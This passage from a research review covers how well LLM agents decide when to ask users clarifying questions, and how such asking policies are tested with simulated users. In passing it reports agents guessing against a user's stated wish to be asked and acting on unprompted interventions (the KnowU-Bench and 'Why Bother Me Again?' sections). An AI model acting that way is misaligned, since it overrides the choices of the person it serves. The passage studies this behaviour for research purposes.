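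*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this doubt with MT-InfoSeek, a set of problems that have no certain answer until the model has obtained k missing facts. Ruth's taxi order has k = 2, because the assistant needs the locations of both hotels. The researchers tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On logic problems, the models judged a problem complete in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to choose which facts to ask for, no model picked the right set more than 40% of the time at k = 2, or 20% at k = 3. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems once they had all the facts, so their failures came from what they asked rather than from an inability to reason.

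A bad first question did surprisingly little harm if the second was good. In that case, 12 of 14 models got enough information almost as often (within 5 percentage points) as when the first question was good. Persistence mattered more, and the correlation between the number of turns a model took and its success in getting enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing. An assistant that underestimates k would ask Ruth where her hotel is, then order one taxi or two without asking about her client's hotel. Ruth would have spent a minute on an answer that didn't improve the decision.

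Models also disagree about what is worth knowing. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) gave 11 models 142 short arguments and measured each model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if an argument was worth pursuing for a given purpose. The correlation between two models' probabilities was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. For one argument and purpose, some models gave a probability close to 1 and others close to 0. The models didn't write any questions and there were no correct answers, so the study can't show which model has better judgement. But it suggests that Ruth's assistant might start asking her about different things if a company replaced the model inside it.

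Some models ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points for long conversations. K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user meant, but it took so many turns that its total score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning step, had lower regret than every other model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the answer arrives

Gulati and colleagues left a piece of information out of a task's instructions and supplied it later in a message from the user. The missing piece was a goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context, and the agents couldn't ask for it. To time the message, the researchers recorded how many actions each model took with complete instructions, then inserted the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts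 succeeded.

| Missing information | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Tool use: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tool use: context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Code repair: goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
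| Code repair: input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Code repair: context | 67% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 75% |

In code repair, unlike in the tool-use tasks, even a very late answer about the goal was much better than none. Answers about constraints made no difference in the tool-use tasks because the agents failed nearly all of them anyway. The results for context are probably mostly noise, since they rest on 5 and 12 cases, and in code repair the agents did worse with complete instructions than with the context missing. The agents succeeded too rarely on the third set of tasks, which were office tasks, to show any clear pattern.

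The results mostly don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Late answers about goals, inputs and constraints still helped in code repair. The clearest exception, answers about inputs that came 90% of the way through the tool-use tasks, is a difference of about two cases out of 28. Late answers did reliably waste work. In code repair, the number of actions that an agent with complete instructions wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest answer to 10.4 with the latest.

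The same researchers then let three models decide whether to ask. Each ran 100 sessions of office tasks, all missing some information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the pattern from the tool-use tasks applies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked early enough to clarify inputs but much too late to clarify goals.

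GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the sessions, which isn't obviously too much when every task lacks something, though Gulati and colleagues call it an over-clarifier. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks, has better evidence that it asks too much. A language model that graded the conversations found excessive questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any questions, and too little clarification in 31% of such runs with Gemini models. GPT-5.2 also asked more often than Claude but completed 3% of its office sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to their questions.

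### Agents with a record of the user's past

In iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues gave the agents a log of 3,051 past events from the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery, and let them message a simulated Jordan. The log settles some of the missing details, and only Jordan can supply the others.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Correct choices, recoverable details | Correct choices, details only Jordan knew | Details only Jordan knew that the agent asked for | Messages per task |
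|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.21 |

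(The paper's text gives the best agent's share as 44.3%.)

The agents rarely had trouble operating the phone. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, but it got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only Jordan knew, but even Opus 5 sent only about one message for every three tasks. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of these details but made the correct choice for 39%, so it probably guessed some of them correctly, although the two figures are averaged differently.

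Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found two ways the agents failed to ask. Sometimes they didn't notice that there was a choice to make. One agent had to book a round trip but wasn't given dates, and it accepted the ones the app had already filled in. At other times they noticed the choice and guessed anyway. Qwen's reasoning often mentioned asking Jordan, then justified a guess instead. The agents asked 2.3 times as often when Jordan's usual option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle prompted more questions than a missing detail did.

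The researchers then told two agents to look for gaps in the request and ask about them before starting. Qwen's success rate rose from 26.2% to 35.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Sonnet 5 asked for 85.0% of the details that only Jordan knew, up from 25.7%, but the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. These percentages imply that it made about 230 requests over the 130 tasks, up from about 50, and that about 130 of them were needless, up from about 20.

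Whether that is an improvement depends on c and s. Sonnet 5 got 19 more tasks right. If each request takes a minute and each failed task loses the user 10 minutes, she saves 190 minutes but spends about 180 more answering questions, a net gain of about 10 minutes. If the agent had added only the necessary requests, she would have spent about 70 more minutes answering questions instead of 180. Reusing answers can't improve the result much, because the details that only Jordan knew concerned a particular occasion, and the log already contained the lasting ones.

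*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 11 models operating an Android phone. The agents saw a log of a simulated user's past actions and could ask that user questions, but could not see the user's profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. It completed 94% of the easy tasks and 71% of the hard ones when the instructions were explicit, but only 44% of the tasks that depended on the user's preferences. Two thirds of its failures on the preference tasks came from clarifying too little. It asked 0.4 questions per task, while Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and succeeded less often.

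KnowU-Bench also includes situations where the user gives no instruction and the agent has to decide whether to act, propose something or do nothing. Sonnet 4.6, which asked too little when it had an instruction, mostly failed here by doing too much. Unwarranted interventions made up 60% of its failures, and another 20% were cases where it should have intervened but didn't.

### Why agents guess

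The most common explanation for why agents ask at the wrong times is their training. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* points to the later stages, in which models learn mostly from single exchanges and are rewarded for answering directly, which gives them little incentive to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds that the usual training data give agents little guidance about when a question is necessary. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers have shown that rewarding questions makes models ask better ones, which doesn't prove that the original rewards caused the problem.

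The tests that developers use may also discourage agents from asking. Ning and colleagues point out that most tests of computer-using agents specify every detail of the task, and that tests of personalisation usually provide a user's history but nobody to ask. An agent tuned to do well on such tests would learn that questions waste steps. None of the studies here tests whether this has happened.

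There is better evidence that agents can ask but don't by default. When Ning and colleagues instructed their two agents to look for gaps, the share of necessary details that each agent asked for more than tripled, without any retraining. The instruction didn't help them avoid unnecessary questions. Agents had the same problem in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, where they asked about irrelevant facts nearly as often as about facts that would change the plan. Asking too much may be harder to fix than asking too little, because the agent has to predict what it would do with each answer.

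### Training agents to ask

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 to ask questions before a writing task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, raised its score from 0.50 to 0.65. Training it instead to imitate sample conversations lowered the score to 0.46.

Imitation worked better in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where a model learned to work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to by imitating an oracle that asked exactly as many questions as each case required. The trained model asked the right number in 89% of the cases that required two questions and 67% of those that required three. With ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, the figures were only 65% and 34%, although the average reward was almost as high. A designer who looked only at the reward would have missed this difference. The two studies may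 disagree about imitation because the oracle's examples showed precisely when to stop asking, while the other study's sample conversations had to prepare the model for unfamiliar situations.

Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee a good result. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that imitation largely corrected how models chose between asking and answering, but the models still struggled to answer correctly after the user had clarified.

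Other methods reward the question itself. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains small Qwen models with one reward for the final result and another for the information that each question gains. The second reward helps the model learn which questions were useful, but it can also encourage too many questions if there is no penalty for asking. When Wang and colleagues removed that penalty from their planning method, it asked 1.79 times as many questions, and the user was worse off overall. However, *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that its reinforcement learning method improved task success and shortened the dialogues.

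All these training methods reward what happens within one conversation, which amounts to current-task valuation. Even an agent trained perfectly with them would therefore have no reason to ask Ruth about hotel floors on the first of six nights.

### Does the rate of asking fall over time?

Ruth wants her assistant to ask less as it gets to know her, without making worse bookings. No study covered here shows a current agent doing both over a long series of tasks in which preferences can change.

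In one experiment, Ning and colleagues varied how much of Jordan's history the agents could see. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the recoverable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. Giving it the full history didn't improve the result. With more history, the agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary. But Qwen also asked for fewer of the details that only Jordan knew, with the share falling from 33.6% to 21.2%. An assistant that behaved like this would seem to be learning about Ruth, but it would also guess more often how many people were coming to dinner. The experiment compared separate runs with different amounts of history, so it doesn't show how one agent changes over time.

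*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows simulated users through a series of tasks. Each of the 56 users makes delivery, restaurant and travel requests in a fixed order, and some preferences change along the way. Averaged over all the models tested, accuracy generally fell during the first ten tasks, even when agents could read the whole history. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average success rate, 50% with the full history and 45% when it had to keep its own notes. These results don't show whether the agents asked fewer questions over time, but an agent that is becoming less accurate should probably ask more.

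Some tasks in VitaBench 2.0 also required the agent to find out something about the current situation, either by asking the user or by looking it up. Claude models scored 27.4 on these tasks, compared with 46.0 on the ordinary personalised ones, and DeepSeek models scored 27.8 and 44.1. Failures to ask the user may not explain the whole gap, since the agent could sometimes look up the answer instead.

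The questions-only agent of Liang and colleagues asked less over time, but its accuracy in the household tasks fell once preferences changed. In the human study in *MultiSessionCollab*, conversations became shorter from session to session, but some participants found that what the agent had learned about them worked less well than stating their preferences again. These participants had shorter conversations but slightly worse results.

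An agent may guess even after identifying that its user prefers to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether agents remember such preferences. One simulated user wanted the agent to ask for each missing detail separately before acting. The agent had correctly identified this preference, but when he asked it to add a trip to a framing shop to his calendar, it filled in two details and told him afterwards. He complained that it should have asked what time he wanted to arrive.

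## How are asking policies tested over many tasks with simulated users?

The user who wanted to be asked about his trip to the framing shop was simulated, so the researchers had a record of what he wanted and could see that the agent had guessed against his wishes. A simulated user has a hidden profile with the right answer to every question, which lets researchers count mistakes that a real user would never report. They can also run ten asking policies on the same 100 tasks, which they couldn't do with a real user like Ruth.

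### Building the test

A test starts with the simulated user's profile. In ActiveWebPref, Wang and colleagues include some attributes that come up in many tasks, some that come up once, and some that never matter. Attributes can also overlap, so that learning one makes another less useful. ActiveWebPref computes the exact value of each answer, so it can measure the questions wasted by an agent that asks about everything personal. The right answers should also be hard to guess. Where possible, Ning and colleagues chose hidden answers that differed from the app's pre-filled values, because otherwise an agent that accepted every default would appear to know its user.

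The designers then write a sequence of tasks and decide how often each preference comes up. Wang and colleagues saved 20 tasks for each user and tested shorter sequences on the first 1, 3, 5 or 10 of those tasks. With new tasks for each length, they couldn't have told whether a result changed because of the length or the tasks. To test preference drift, designers also need to record the point at which the profile changes.

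The simulated user should answer only what the agent asks. Suppose the agent asks a simulated Ruth about her seat, and she replies that she wants the aisle and never flies before nine. The agent has learned two preferences from one question, so a policy that asks too little will look better than it is. The program in ActiveWebPref prevents this by answering only questions that match exactly one attribute.

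The designers also need to compare the policy with at least one that never asks, one that always asks, one that asks at random, one that uses a fixed confidence threshold, and a reference policy that knows the hidden answers. All of them should use the same memory and method of choosing actions, so that any difference in results comes from the questions. They should also get the same chances to ask. Wang and colleagues gave their own method, APA, a chance to ask before the first task but didn't give current-task valuation one, which may explain part of APA's lead.

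### Measuring the result

The main measure is net utility, which subtracts the burden of all questions from the value of all tasks. If U_t is the value of the result at task t and the agent asks Q questions at a cost of c each,

net utility = Σ_t U_t − c × Q

Wang and colleagues let questions differ in effort and sensitivity, so they subtract 0.5 times the total effort and 0.25 times the total disclosure.

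Regret is the net utility of the reference policy minus that of the tested policy. Over ten tasks in ActiveWebPref, regret was 0.77 for asking nothing, 0.40 for current-task valuation and 0.30 for APA. The reference policy has to obey the same limits as the tested policy, or regret will include losses that no policy could have avoided. Wang and colleagues found their reference by checking every set of questions that the limits allowed at every task, which meant covering up to 36,404 combinations of task and known answers for a single user. This was possible only because each user had at most 12 preferences worth considering.

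Net utility and regret don't show what a policy did wrong, so a test also needs the query rate at each task number:

query rate at task t = users asked at task t / all users

If test designers control how often preferences recur across tasks, they can calculate what share of users an agent should ask at each task. When each task depends on one of 20 equally common preferences, an agent that asks about each preference only the first time it comes up should ask 38% of users at task 20. If it asks 60% of them, it is probably repeating questions.

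Researchers define the share of needless questions in at least two ways. Ning and colleagues, who separate details that the history shows from details only the user can supply, use

needless share = 1 − (new details only the user could supply) / (all requests)

They count a message that asks for three things as three requests, so an agent can't improve its score by combining questions. Wang and colleagues instead call a question needless if the answer never improved the result of any task. By that definition, a question that only confirms the agent's guess is needless. If the assistant is 60% sure that Ruth wants an aisle seat and rightly asks, she will confirm its guess six times in ten, so 60% of even a perfect policy's questions could count as needless. Ning and colleagues' definition avoids this problem but ignores the stakes, so a question about which newspaper the user wants counts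 as necessary if only she knows the answer.

The opposite failure has its own measure:

missed share = valuable preferences never learned / all valuable preferences

Wang and colleagues count a preference as valuable if learning only that preference would have raised the user's total score by more than the penalty for asking plus a margin of 0.2. Among users with at least one preference that was worth asking about only because it could be reused, current-task valuation missed 46% of valuable preferences over 20 tasks and APA missed 15%. The reference policy had the highest net utility but missed 17%, so the goal shouldn't be to miss none.

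Recovery time measures how an agent copes with preference drift. One definition is

recovery time = tasks that use the changed preference before the agent starts getting it right again

with "right again" meaning, say, three correct actions in a row. For an assistant that asks about seats every 14 flights and hears no complaints, it averages 6.5 flights. A success rate for a whole phase, like those in the four-phase test of Liang and colleagues, doesn't contain this information. An agent that gets the first nine of 30 tasks wrong and then recovers has the same 70% as one that keeps making mistakes until the end. Researchers should report separately how many users' agents never recovered, because leaving them out would make the average recovery time look too short.

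### Why short tests mislead

This example uses the earlier model, in which each task depends on one of 20 equally likely preferences. A right action scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (s = 1), each question subtracts 0.1, and an uninformed guess is right half the time. An agent that always asks scores 0.9 per task. An agent that asks only the first time each preference comes up averages about 4.5 questions over five tasks and 19.9 over 100. In the last two columns of the table, preferences also drift with h = 0.01, and the user never corrects the agent or returns to an earlier preference.

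| Policy | 5 tasks | 100 tasks | 5 tasks, h = 0.01 | 100 tasks, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 2.50 | 50 | 2.50 | 50 |
| Always ask | 4.50 | 90 | 4.50 | 90 |
| Ask once per preference | 4.55 | 98 | 4.54 | 72 |

A short test can hide both the main benefit of remembering answers and its main danger. Over five tasks, the agent with a memory leads by only 0.05 points, because it has had little chance to reuse answers. In a test with 20 users, one extra wrong action would cancel that lead. Over 100 tasks, it leads by 8 points. But if users' preferences drift, it ends up 18 points behind the agent that always asks, because it keeps acting on old answers. The five-task test shows almost none of this loss.

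### Making a fair comparison

A policy can score badly because it asks the wrong questions or because it asks too many. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues limited several simple policies to the total number of questions APA had asked each user. A language model that ranked preferences by importance scored 5.63 without this limit and 6.19 with it, so much of its poor result came from asking too many questions. Even with the limit, this policy and one that asked at random (6.23) scored below a policy that asked nothing (6.29), so badly chosen questions left users worse off than no questions at this limit.

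The ranking model's questions took about the same total effort as APA's, but it asked fewer of them (3.0 per user, compared with 3.7) because it picked more demanding ones. The effort allowance didn't cover disclosure, and the ranking model's questions revealed nearly six times as much sensitive information as APA's.

The result also depends on how much a question burdens the user, which nobody knows exactly. The next table uses the average results that Wang and colleagues published for ten tasks to show net utility at other levels of burden. For each level, the weights for effort and disclosure are multiplied by the same factor.

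| Policy | Free questions | Published prices | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Current-task valuation | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| APA | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Ask everything | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.6 | −2.1 |

A different policy scores best in each column, so a researcher who reported only one column could make any of the four look best. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policies that weigh the penalty for asking, because they chose their questions under the published penalties and would have asked fewer under higher ones. A proper test would run each policy again at every penalty.

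Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as one observation. ActiveWebPref's 180 test users with ten tasks each produce 1,800 results, but these aren't independent, because an answer at the second task can affect the next eight. If results for the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,800 results carry as much information as about 490 independent ones (1,800 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Treating them all as independent would make the margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

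Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating each user's whole sequence as one observation. They draw 180 users at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between two policies on those users' complete sequences. They repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the difference depends on which users were in the test. APA's lead of 0.091 over current-task valuation has a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.174. By the same standard, the 130 tasks in Ning and colleagues' test amount to a single observation, because they all belong to one invented man, Jordan Avery. The test can show which agent serves Jordan best, but not how much the agents' results vary from user to user.

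### Three ways to simulate a user

*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) reviews how researchers build simulated users. Older simulated users follow explicit rules or learn patterns from logs of real behaviour. Newer ones are language models that play a person described in their instructions. Designers can also combine these approaches, for example by using rules to choose the user's actions and a language model to word them.

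| Type | How it answers "Aisle or window?" | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Looks up the seat in the profile | Gives the same answer every time, and every setting is adjustable | Handles only questions in a fixed format |
| Language model | Reads the profile and writes a reply | Can respond to any question | May reveal too much or invent a preference |
| Hybrid | Rules pick the answer and decide whether to reply; a model writes it | Natural wording with controlled content | The model may misread the question |

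Wang and colleagues simulate the user with rules, so their results don't depend on whether a real person would have understood the agent's question. Ning and colleagues simulate the user with a language model, so the agent has to write a question that makes sense. But their test relies on the model following its instruction not to reveal details the agent didn't ask for, which researchers can check by counting such details in its replies.

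Balog and Zhai list five properties of a good simulator. It should behave as real users do in similar situations (validity). Researchers should be able to understand its behaviour and adjust it through clear settings (interpretability). Its decisions should follow a realistic account of how people think, including limited memory and fatigue (cognitive plausibility). Simulated users should differ from one another and include a few unusual ones (variation), and they should learn as they go (adaptability). Adaptability matters especially in long tests, because users may change how they write requests. Once Ruth trusts her assistant to remember things, for example, she may start writing "the usual hotel", and the assistant has to work out which one she means.

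These properties can conflict. A simulator trained on large logs may predict behaviour well, but it has no setting for making the user less patient. For testing asking policies, it is probably worth giving up some accuracy to get such a setting. Researchers are least sure how often people answer and how soon they tire of answering, so they need to vary both.

### How simulated users differ from people

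Most simulated users in these tests know exactly what they want, answer every permitted question, and never lose patience, however many questions the agent asks. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, describe a "superuser" effect, in which simulators built on language models draw on more knowledge than most people have and give answers that are too perfect. They add that language models may have information about patience as a concept but lack the data to reproduce how people lose it.

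Two studies from 2026 measured the gap between simulated and real users with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that handle flight bookings and shop orders. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The researchers compared 31 simulators with the participants on how they wrote, gave information, handled uncertainty, reacted to problems and rated the agent, and on how often the agent succeeded with them. On these measures combined, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

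Some differences between simulated and real users affect how asking policies score. A simulated customer may open with her full name, e-mail address, order number and date of purchase, while a real one typically gives her first name and says she needs help with a return. With the simulated customer, an agent that asks too little gets those details anyway, so it scores better than it should. But simulated answers that are always clear and correct make questions look more useful than they are, which favours agents that ask too much. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

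Simulated users are also a poor guide to how much a question burdens a real user. GPT-5.1 rated talking to the agent more favourably than people did. On scales that ran from 0 to a few points, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human and 0.83 higher for whether the customer would use it again. A designer can therefore learn very little about c from a simulated user's report that ten questions were no trouble.

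The automatic score may not match people's judgement either. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what users care about. However, some of the disagreement may be the participants' mistake, because a customer can't see the shop's database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. Other researchers have also found errors in τ-bench itself.

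For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in nine groups, eight of about 40 people and one of 22. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

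Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the "never succeeded" group by chance. Even a perfect simulator would then seem to underestimate the agent on those tasks. Luck could also explain some of the drop from 60% to 39%, but with so few tasks at each level, it is hard to tell how much.

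The gap between simulated and real success rates also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A designer who set an agent's thresholds with simulated users would therefore tune it more to some customers than to others.

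Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who caused the failures. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the user alone in 62.2%. Real users misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. If they answer an agent's questions in the same way, the reliability of an answer, r, is lower than the value used in most simulations.

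The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations between people and language models about maths problems and documents. Simulators that had a profile of the user's background and writing style produced ratings of the assistants that agreed fairly well with people's (rank correlation 0.7 on both tasks). This suggests that simulated users can help rank assistants even if the ratings are too high or too low. But the study compared ratings of whole conversations, and two policies that differ only in when they ask may be much harder to tell apart.

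None of these three comparisons tests an agent that serves the same person for months and remembers her answers. They also can't show whether simulated users forget, lose patience or change their minds over 100 tasks as people do, which matters most for an asking policy.

### Making a simulated result credible

Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They point to tests of search engines, where incomplete data hardly change which engine ranks higher. For asking policies, whether an imperfect simulator is useful depends on the flaw. In the earlier 20-preference model, without drift, one agent asks about each preference once, while another asks the first three times a preference comes up and then follows the majority answer. If users never make mistakes, the first agent scores 98.0 over 100 tasks and the second 94.3. If one answer in ten is wrong, they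 score 88.0 and 88.7. Testing with a simulator that always answers correctly would therefore favor the wrong policy for users who make mistakes at that rate.

Researchers can address this by deliberately adding mistakes and refusals to the simulated users' replies and seeing when the ranking of policies changes. In this example, it changes when about 8% of answers are wrong. Researchers can also vary the share of questions that users ignore, the share they can't answer, and the number of questions after which they stop replying. If the ranking holds across every plausible setting, the simulator's flaws matter much less.

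Testing with a second simulator helps show whether a result depends on the language model that plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only that model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger difference than many papers report between agents. The second simulator should preferably be of a different type, such as a rule-based one, because several language models may all be too cooperative in the same way.

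Instructing a language model to behave more like a person is less dependable. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the gap for the groups where it had been largest. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four models trained specifically to imitate users didn't beat the best general models.

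Testing with simulated users doesn't remove the need for human participants. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulated users, then with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the agents' ranking holds. Researchers who use human conversations to improve a simulator should use different ones to evaluate it.

A small study may not show which of two similar policies is better. With 180 simulated users, the margin of error on APA's lead was about ±0.08. With 30 it would be about ±0.19, twice the lead, and real people would probably vary more than simulated ones. But a study in which 30 people each answer 20 questions could measure how often answers are wrong to within roughly 4 percentage points, even if some people are more careless than others. Researchers could then use that error rate in the simulator and check whether it is above or below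 the 8%.

The participants should also bring their own errands. In both τ-bench studies, people played customers whose wishes the researchers had written, so the agent could not learn their own long-standing preferences. With real errands there is no hidden profile to score the agent against, so the researchers would have to show people a random sample of their bookings afterwards and ask which they would have made differently.
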